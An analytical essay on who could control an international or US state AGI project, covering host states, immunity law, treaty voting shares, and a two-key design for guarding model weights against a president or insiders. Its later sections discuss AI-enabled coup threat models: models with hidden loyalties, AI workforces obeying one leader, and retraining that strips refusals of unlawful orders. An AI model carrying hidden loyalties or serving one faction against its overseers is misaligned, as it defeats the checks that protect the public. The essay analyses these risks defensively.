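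Governments that leave a treaty organisation also sometimes rejoin it. The US left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and 2018, rejoined each time, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. A body that looks after world heritage can tolerate such departures, but a country that left an AGI project might take a copy of the model with it and have no reason to return.

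### What the host state controls

Host agreements usually make an organisation's premises inviolable, so the host's police and officials may not enter without the consent of the organisation's head. CERN has this protection in Switzerland and France. But the Swiss agreement reserves the government's right to take precautions for the country's security, and a host would have many more occasions to use such a clause over a powerful AI model than over a particle accelerator.

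The host state can also control utilities that an organisation needs. CERN gets most of its electricity from France, and during Europe's energy shortage in 2022 it willingly agreed to its French supplier's request to start its winter shutdown two weeks early. By contrast, in December 2025 Israel's parliament voted to cut off water and electricity to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and in January 2026 Israeli bulldozers demolished buildings in the agency's East Jerusalem compound. The UN insisted that the compound was inviolable, while Israel said that the agency had no immunity there. Israel's claim to govern East Jerusalem is itself disputed, but Israel was able to carry out the demolition without that dispute being resolved.

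A host country can also keep people out. Before the UN General Assembly in 2025, the US refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials, although it had agreed to let delegates reach the UN's headquarters in New York. If the country hosting an AGI project's computers refused entry to the project's foreign inspectors, they would have to trust what they could see remotely.

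A country that is neither host nor member may still have power over an organisation's suppliers. The US has never joined the International Criminal Court in The Hague, but after it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor in February 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. An AGI project outside the US would probably still depend on American chips and software, so an American president could still put pressure on it even if it moved to Geneva.

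Seizure would also be more useful to the host of an AGI project than to the host of a physics laboratory. A host that seized CERN's accelerators would need thousands of cooperative specialists to run them, but a host that copied a model would need only a few. Under CERN's convention, if the organisation dissolves, the country where it has its seat winds up its affairs. In an AGI project, the same rule would give the host the weights when nobody else was left to object.

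### Immunity in American law

An organisation with staff or computers in the United States depends partly on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 for its legal protection. Once the president designates an organisation, the Act protects its property from search and confiscation and makes its archives inviolable. But the president may withhold or limit these privileges by executive order, and may revoke the designation if he judges that the organisation has abused its privileges. In 1983 President Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, without protecting it from searches, and President Obama added that protection in 2009. Because the president can remove these protections, the Act alone would not secure an AGI project against him.

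The Act also gives these organisations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen from Gujarat, India, sued the World Bank's private-sector lending arm, which had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station that they blamed for polluting their air and water. The corporation claimed the complete immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the Act follows the modern rule, under which people can sue a foreign government over commercial activity connected with the United States.

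The villagers still lost, because Judge John Bates found that their case rested mainly on conduct in India, and an appeals court agreed in 2021. An AGI project that sold access to its model from a data centre in Virginia could not count on that defence. Chief Justice Roberts noted in *Jam* that an organisation's charter can provide for more immunity than the Act does, so the project's founders should write the immunity it needs into the treaty. They might reasonably leave people some way to sue for harm, since complete immunity would also protect a reckless laboratory.

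American courts would be more suspicious if the organisation tried to regulate people. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the EPA had to follow pesticide limits that the parties to the ozone treaty had agreed after the US ratified it. The appeals court in Washington held that such decisions were not binding federal law, partly because it doubted that Congress could let an international body make law for Americans. An international AGI project could therefore train its own model, but stopping an American company from training another would require a US statute, and probably a US agency whose head the president could dismiss.

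It is also uncertain whether Congress can stop a president from leaving a treaty. The Supreme Court avoided the question in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), after President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an Act of Congress, but nobody has tested that law in court. Congress could attach the same condition to an AGI treaty, but a president could still stay in and send a delegate who voted against everything.

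### Proposals for an international AI laboratory

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different things. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European-led laboratory with €30 billion to €35 billion for its first three years, most of it for computing. That November the European Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot that it also linked to the CERN idea. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools researchers, data and computing time, with no single site and no council of governments like CERN's. The comparison therefore rests more on CERN's reputation for cooperation than on its legal form.

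Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a far more ambitious body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such development. It would concentrate on safety, keep its systems under very tight security and share the benefits among its members. The proposal expressly leaves aside whether the ban is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. It also does not allocate votes or choose a host country, so it is unclear who could order a copy of the weights.

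The most detailed plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries that accepted the project's restrictions on training. Companies could buy shares, but without voting rights.

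Members would need approval before training any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations. The project would own its models and hire one or more AI companies to build them. Half of its computers would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The table shows what these rules would let the US do.

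| Decision | What it would take | Could the US do it alone? | Could the others do it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half of the votes | Yes | No |
| Releasing the weights, deploying a model or choosing the developer | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | No | No |
| Unlocking the encrypted weights | Six of the nine founders | No | Yes |
| Shutting down a data centre | Not specified; perhaps any one founder | Perhaps | Perhaps |

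The requirement for six founders is the main check on American control, but it is missing from the draft treaty at the end of the note, which asks only for two-thirds of the votes on major decisions. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, countries would hold at most 77 per cent of the equity. The American 52 per cent would then be slightly more than two-thirds of the voting shares, and the US could release the weights over the objections of every other country. The omission is easy to fix, but it shows that control of the organisation can depend on one sentence, which negotiators might drop to save time.

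The budget is not on the list of major decisions, so the US could apparently set it alone, which it could not do in Intelsat's early years. The draft also has no rule on who must approve a member government's own use of the model. An American president who wanted to search his opponents' messages might argue that this was ordinary use of a system the members had already agreed to deploy. Rules are also missing on how the members would choose or dismiss the project's head, and on what happens to the computers and the weights when a country leaves.

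### Objections to the Intelsat model

Forethought replies to worries about American dominance that the US would probably not join on worse terms and would likely build AGI alone instead. This is a fair answer on votes but less convincing on custody, because the US would have half of the computers on its own soil. A model must be decrypted while it runs, so dividing the encryption key protects stored copies much better than it protects a model running in Virginia. Soldiers who controlled the building could also disconnect a foreign leader's switch. Special chips can keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, but whoever holds the chips has plenty of time to attack them.

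Treaties take a long time to negotiate, and AI is developing quickly. Forethought answers that the Intelsat agreements took only two years from the American statute, because the US negotiated with a few rich allies and left the hardest questions until later. But the US had a strong bargaining position, since the Europeans had no satellites of their own to fall back on and COMSAT had already ordered the first satellite. The US depends more on its allies for AI, especially for Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips, and Forethought accepts that more equal bargaining might take longer.

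Leaving questions until later would also be more dangerous under the 2026 draft than it was at Intelsat. At Intelsat, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could look forward to a better deal. The 2026 draft postpones the definitive agreement until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. If AGI greatly increased the leading country's advantage, that country would have little reason to give up votes five years later.

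Each additional member makes secrecy harder to maintain. In 2025 Forethought suggested limiting full membership to the five English-speaking intelligence allies, or giving full access to the technology to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. The 2026 plan adds four more founders because of their place in the chip industry, which strengthens the coalition's bargaining position but gives foreign spies four more governments to target. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder and that bureaucracy could lead to mistakes or let a rival catch up.

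The last objection is that the organisation itself might become too powerful. The plan gives it a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it can slow down or pause without a rival overtaking it. Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, because each member will fear the others and insist on safeguards, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Concentration of power is still one of Forethought's main hesitations, and it only tentatively prefers an international project. One alternative is to leave development with companies and spread their shares among investors in many countries. This would avoid a single public laboratory, but the companies would still be subject to the governments where they operate.

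A monopoly would also take away the outside job offers that help scientists at a national laboratory resist misuse. If the members had banned advanced AI everywhere else, the project's managers would know that an engineer who refused an order could not take her skills to a competitor.

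## Dividing an AGI project among these forms

Forethought's plan would have several countries share an AGI project, while most American proposals would have the United States run one itself. Supporters of the American proposals have written far more about building AGI quickly than about who could refuse a president's order. None of the forms described so far could safely run a whole project, but Congress could divide the work among several.

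### What the American proposals say about control

The main official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. All twelve commissioners backed a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. They wanted Congress to give the executive broad power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a DX rating, the higher of two ratings that oblige suppliers to fill government orders first. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left this to the executive branch.

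Multiyear contracts would make it easier to plan a project that needs new power stations. They would also weaken Congress's simplest way of stopping such a project without the president's agreement, which is to fund it for short periods and let the money run out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), that the government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. He wants "a sane chain of command" because he thinks no chief executive or nonprofit board should control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He trusts the government more because courts, laws and generals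 who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the other checks would be. Since *Slaughter*, confirmation would let senators block appointments to the project but not stop the president from dismissing the people they had confirmed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones he examined were holding up, but that the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner had predicted.

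Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought have been warier. In 2024 they tentatively concluded that merging all Western AGI work into one project would be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) then described three ways a small group might use AI to take over a country. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that other people later rely on. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable models for themselves and use their advantage in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup. A state project would be open to all three, and its leaders would already have the government's authority.

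### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's arrangements leave advanced AI with private companies. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The government does not appoint the auditors. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements.

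Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force. He chaired the SEC when it replaced the PCAOB's board in December 2017. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, the other members include the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump can dismiss every member, including, since *Slaughter*, the FTC's chairman. The Force will not do research itself. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

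Other departments have since organised themselves around it. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force that will be its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they seek charges in a case involving AI. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate investigations, but it would also warn political appointees early if a prosecutor began to look at an official's misuse of a government model. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and kept its programmes unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

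The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing for the government. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the centre evaluate early versions of their models. The centre is part of an executive department, so the president can control it through the commerce secretary. If the Force recommended a state AGI project in February, every public body now coordinating or testing AI for the government would already be in the president's chain of command.

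### Which forms may hold each function

Training and studying a model doesn't involve giving anyone orders, so most of the forms could do it. A contractor, a trust, a private nonprofit, a treaty organisation or an ordinary department can employ researchers and run computers. It is doubtful that an agency of Congress could build AGI, because the Supreme Court has protected such agencies for helping Congress with its own work, and building AGI goes far beyond that. Selling stock to technology companies, as the Reserve Banks do to commercial banks, would add no protection from executive control, because the Federal Reserve's exception depends on monetary policy.

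Custody of the weights and computers should go to a body that can own them, such as a trust, a private nonprofit or a treaty organisation. A corporation like the PCAOB can own them too, but the agency above it chooses its directors. A contractor at a national laboratory usually looks after weights that already belong to the government. An office of Congress could keep a copy for testing. But if it held the only copy and refused to return it, it would have the kind of veto that the Supreme Court rejected in the airports case.

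Testing and audit suit an office of Congress best, because *Buckley* leaves investigation to the legislature. In a Westminster country an officer of parliament could do the same work, often with stronger powers to demand evidence. Private auditors can test a model with the owner's consent, as they will under the accord, but the company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

Who may decide whether a model is deployed depends on who owns it. A project deciding whether to release its own model acts as its owner, so a trust or a private nonprofit may make that decision. Forbidding another developer to release a model is an exercise of executive power. In the United States, officials the president can dismiss must make the final decision, though nonprofits, offices of Congress and treaty bodies may advise them. A Westminster parliament could give the decision to its own officer.

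Only the executive can use the system to fight a war or police the country. Congress can prohibit some uses by statute, and judges, whom the president cannot dismiss, can decide whether to issue a warrant for a search. A president who wanted to search opposition politicians' private messages would need a warrant. But if his staff already had the weights, they could run the search without telling a judge, so the warrant rule is much more useful when someone else holds the weights. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make parts of American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. A contractor that held an AGI model's weights would possess the equivalent of a finished weapon, and government lawyers would use the comparison to demand that the armed forces keep the weights instead.

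### Counting the people who must agree

The table shows how many people besides the president or premier must agree to remove the head of a body who refuses an order. The counts assume that every seat is filled and everyone votes.

| Form | Whose agreement he needs | How many | How many he can replace at will | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency with one director | Nobody's | 0 | None needed | A day |
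| Agency of Congress (GAO) | A majority of the House, and enough senators to end debate | 218 + 60 = 278 | None | Weeks at least, for notice and a hearing |
| Mixed trust board (Smithsonian) | A majority of 17 regents | 9 | None | One meeting if nine agree; up to about six years if he has to wait for terms to end |
| Regional bank (Federal Reserve) | A majority of seven governors | 4 | None | One vote if four agree; about seven years if he has to wait for terms to end |
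| Nonprofit regulator (PCAOB) | A majority of five SEC commissioners | 3 | All 3 | Days, if at least one commissioner is willing |
| Contractor-operated laboratory (Los Alamos) | The contracting officer, and either the energy secretary or the NNSA administrator | 1 + 1 = 2 | Both, one of them through the secretary | Days or weeks |
| Private nonprofit with nine directors who choose their successors | A majority of the directors | 5 | None | One meeting if five agree; otherwise he has no ordinary means |
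| Officer of parliament (Ontario) | A majority of 124 legislators, to abolish the post | 63 − 1 = 62 | None, though he leads their party | Three weeks |
| Treaty laboratory (CERN) | Two-thirds of 25 member governments | 17 − 1 = 16 | None | One Council meeting |

The totals alone are not enough to rank the forms. Sixty-two legislators from a premier's own party may all vote the same way, as they did in Ontario. The Smithsonian's nine regents are a better protection than one would expect from their number, because the seats on their board are filled in five different ways and no single election changes them all.

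Some of the waiting times would also disappear in an AI project. If Congress copied the Reserve Banks' structure, the president could probably dismiss the laboratories' central board at will, without waiting seven years for its members' terms to end. At Los Alamos he would not need to remove the director, because the contracting officer can demand a copy of the data.

Combining forms helps only if the official needs every one of them to agree. If a trust and a contractor each had a complete copy of the weights, he would ask the contractor and bypass the trust. Likewise, testing by an inspector in Congress does little to slow him down if he needs nothing from the inspector.

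### A project with two keys

Suppose Congress creates an AGI project by statute and divides it among three bodies. A company owned by universities runs the laboratory under contract and employs the director. A trust with a board like the Smithsonian's owns the weights, so a contracting officer cannot demand them as government data. An office of Congress keeps on-site inspectors who read the access records and report anything unusual to the leaders of both parties the same day.

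The project encrypts every stored copy of the weights, and decrypting a copy takes two keys. The director holds one key. The other is split, by a method known since 1979, into 17 shares, one for each board member. Any nine shares recover the key, but eight reveal nothing about it. The inspectors have no key and cannot give orders, which keeps their office within the limits set by *Bowsher*.

The six legislators on the board are the design's main legal weakness. Government lawyers would cite the airports case and argue that the board's key gives members of Congress a veto over how the executive uses a federal asset. The trust would answer that it owns the weights and is declining to lend them. Replacing the legislators with citizens would weaken the government's argument but not remove it, because Congress would still appoint the citizens.

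It is hard to predict who would win in court, so the statute should, like the 1985 deficit law, include a fallback in case the trust loses. For example, the stored weights could stay locked until Congress chooses a new holder for the second key. Without a fallback, a court might strike down the board's role and leave the president with a working project and only one key left to obtain.

### The president orders the weights handed over

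The president tells the director to give a copy of the weights to a team at the White House. She refuses.

#### Dismissal

The president cannot fire the director, because she works for the contractor. The energy secretary and a contracting officer can force the contractor to remove her by alleging serious deficiencies in its performance. This might take a week or two, and the inspectors would report it on the first day. Her successor may then agree to use the first key. By then the design has delayed the president and made the dispute public, and he still needs nine regents.

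But the keys protect only stored copies, and an engineer with enough access might be able to copy the weights while the model was running. The new director might need to persuade only a few engineers. The project could slow them down by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second, a complete copy takes about 23 days. Such a connection could still carry a great deal of text to the model's users. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the guards would also have to search people, and they would need an employer other than the energy secretary.

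#### Contract termination

The department could instead end the contract on the ground that this is in the government's interest. The usual competition for a new operator takes many months, but procurement law has exceptions for urgency and national security, so an interim operator could probably take over much sooner. Most of the staff would stay, as they did when Los Alamos changed hands. The new operator would appoint a director and receive the first key. Termination therefore achieves little more than dismissal, but the threat of it is serious enough that the universities that own the contractor might replace the director themselves.

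#### Funding

The White House budget office could withhold the project's appropriation. This would probably break the Impoundment Control Act, and the inspectors could say so publicly. But the project would still have to pay its staff while GAO or a court considered the matter, and it would soon have to stop training new models.

The board could withstand a loss of funding better than the laboratory could. Keeping an encrypted copy in a safe costs almost nothing, so regents willing to let the project stop could hold out for years. The Smithsonian's regents did not have that freedom because they had museums to keep open. AGI regents would feel similar pressure if a rival country seemed close to overtaking the project, and a president could offer to release the money in return for nine votes. A reserve fund covering a year of salaries would help them refuse.

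Congress could try to protect the project with a new law. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, Democrats had won at least 252 House seats and 54 Senate seats in the November 2026 election, with some races still undecided. To override a veto, they would need at most 38 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. A Republican president could therefore block the law unless a large part of his own party voted to override.

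#### Security clearances

The president could put the director out of the laboratory within a day by revoking her clearance, and she could do very little about it. The president could also revoke the clearances of the nine citizen regents. The other eight regents (the chief justice, the vice president and the six legislators) do not need clearances because their offices entitle them to see secrets.

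Under the Smithsonian's rules, eight regents make a quorum, so five votes can carry a decision. The vice president chooses the three senators on the board, so he and they could supply four of the five. By revoking nine regents' clearances, the president would have reduced the number of regents he needed from nine to five. Dividing the key prevents this, because recovering it takes nine shares however few regents attend. The statute would have to stop five regents from voting to change the number of shares required. A citizen could keep a share in a safe without seeing any secrets, though government lawyers would probably claim that the share was itself a secret.

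The clearance power would do more damage to the inspectors. Executive agencies control the clearances of most people who work for Congress, so the president could revoke every inspector's clearance before doing anything he wanted to hide. Legislators could visit the site, but few of them could interpret its access records. If every inspector were suddenly removed, Congress would at least know that something was wrong.

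#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts that serve national defence, and lets him control the distribution of scarce materials and services. It might let him order the contractor to copy the weights for the Pentagon. It is less clear that the Act covers a federal trust, or that a contract for "services" can make an owner give up its property. The Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers are temporary, so a president can use them only if Congress has renewed them.

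The Act would be more useful for starting again elsewhere. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use it to compel companies to work for a government project and to take control of the necessary computing power, which might in practice end frontier training anywhere else. The two keys protect only the trust's weights, so a president who could not get those could still have AI companies build him a similar model and send them the new chips. This might take a year or more, or much less if the companies already had a comparable model.

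A lack of money would not necessarily stop a president either. In 2019, after Congress gave Trump less than he wanted for a border wall, he declared a national emergency and moved $3.6 billion of military construction funds to the wall. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him. That amount would not pay for a frontier AGI project, but it would pay for a lot of computing on existing machines.

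#### Physical seizure

Finally, the president could send soldiers or federal agents. After *Youngstown*, he would need authority from Congress to seize a private company's property, but a state project's site probably belongs to the government, and he would say he was only securing a federal building. The trust would have a better case for the weights, because it owns them. It could ask a judge for an emergency order, and its ownership should make it easier to show an injury than it was for the Comptroller General in *Walker v. Cheney*. Congress should give the trust the right to use its own lawyers, since the Justice Department would be on the other side.

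A judge might act within a day or two, but armed agents in control of the machines could copy a running model in hours, because they would not need the slow outside connection. If the staff shut the machines down first, the agents would have only encrypted copies, and would need both keys or a great deal of time to decrypt them. The result would depend on whether somebody in the building reached the switch and was prepared to disobey the agents.

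The design fails at this point if the president moves quickly and finds a few people to help him. A court could later order him to return the weights and delete every copy, but nobody could be sure he had complied. He would still have to use soldiers, in public, to do what he could do at an ordinary agency with a single email, and some of the people he needed might refuse.

### Could insiders seize an insulated project?

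These obstacles would also protect a director whom the president had good reason to stop. She would control a system that might be better than any other at hacking and persuasion, and nobody would have elected her. Aschenbrenner's complaint about chief executives and nonprofit boards applies equally to her. Voters can replace a president, as Roberts emphasised in *Slaughter*, but the regents might not understand what the director was doing until it was too late to stop her.

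The second key also restrains her, because she cannot release a stored copy without nine regents, but it would not stop her from misusing the running model inside the laboratory. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best models with several institutions. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. In this project the inspectors would need their own access to the latest model, because they would probably miss hidden behaviour if their tools were much weaker than the director's.

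The president could also have the power to stop the model but not to use it. Under the Los Alamos contract, an official can already halt the work for up to 90 days. Congress could let the president, the director or the board switch the AGI model off, but require the director and the board to agree before anyone copied it or put it to a new use. A president who suspected a plot could act at once, and he would gain nothing from a false accusation except a delay. That delay could still do harm if a foreign rival were ahead, and a hostile president might order halts repeatedly, so the law should make him explain each one to Congress and limit how often he could order them.

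Dividing the project seems to guard against misuse by insiders better than putting all of it under the president. The president's own staff could misuse it too, and they would have the rest of the government to help them.

### What happens when AI replaces the staff?

Robert Bacher could make Groves back down in 1943 because Groves needed physicists. A president who wants engineers to copy a model's weights, or analysts to read thousands of private messages, also needs people who might refuse or tell a reporter. Aschenbrenner thinks this protection will disappear. He writes that the head of a private AI company could stage a coup without his employees' cooperation, because by then AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government laboratory. Davidson and colleagues treat an AI workforce loyal to one leader as one of the main routes to a coup.

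One reply is that developers can train the AI systems themselves to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them, and inspectors can test whether they do. Such a system might be more reliable than an engineer who fears losing a job. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal, and a technician might do this in an afternoon. The board's key would therefore have to cover changes to the model's training and standing instructions as well as copies of its weights. The nine regents would then have to approve technical changes every week, or delegate the routine ones to someone who would become the new target of pressure.

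Congress could also reserve certain jobs for people even after AI could do them more cheaply. For example, two engineers with different employers might have to be present whenever anyone opened the machines or connected a new disk. This would cost very little compared with the computers, but it would slow the project slightly, and managers would ask for exemptions whenever a competitor seemed to be catching up.

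If a president needs the approval of nine regents, replacing the laboratory's staff with AI does not reduce that number. This is a good reason to rely more on the board and less on the engineers to check the president as the technology improves. But the regents would need to understand what they were approving. If they asked the project's own model to explain each request, whoever had trained it could influence their decisions, so they should have their own advisers and a model from another supplier.
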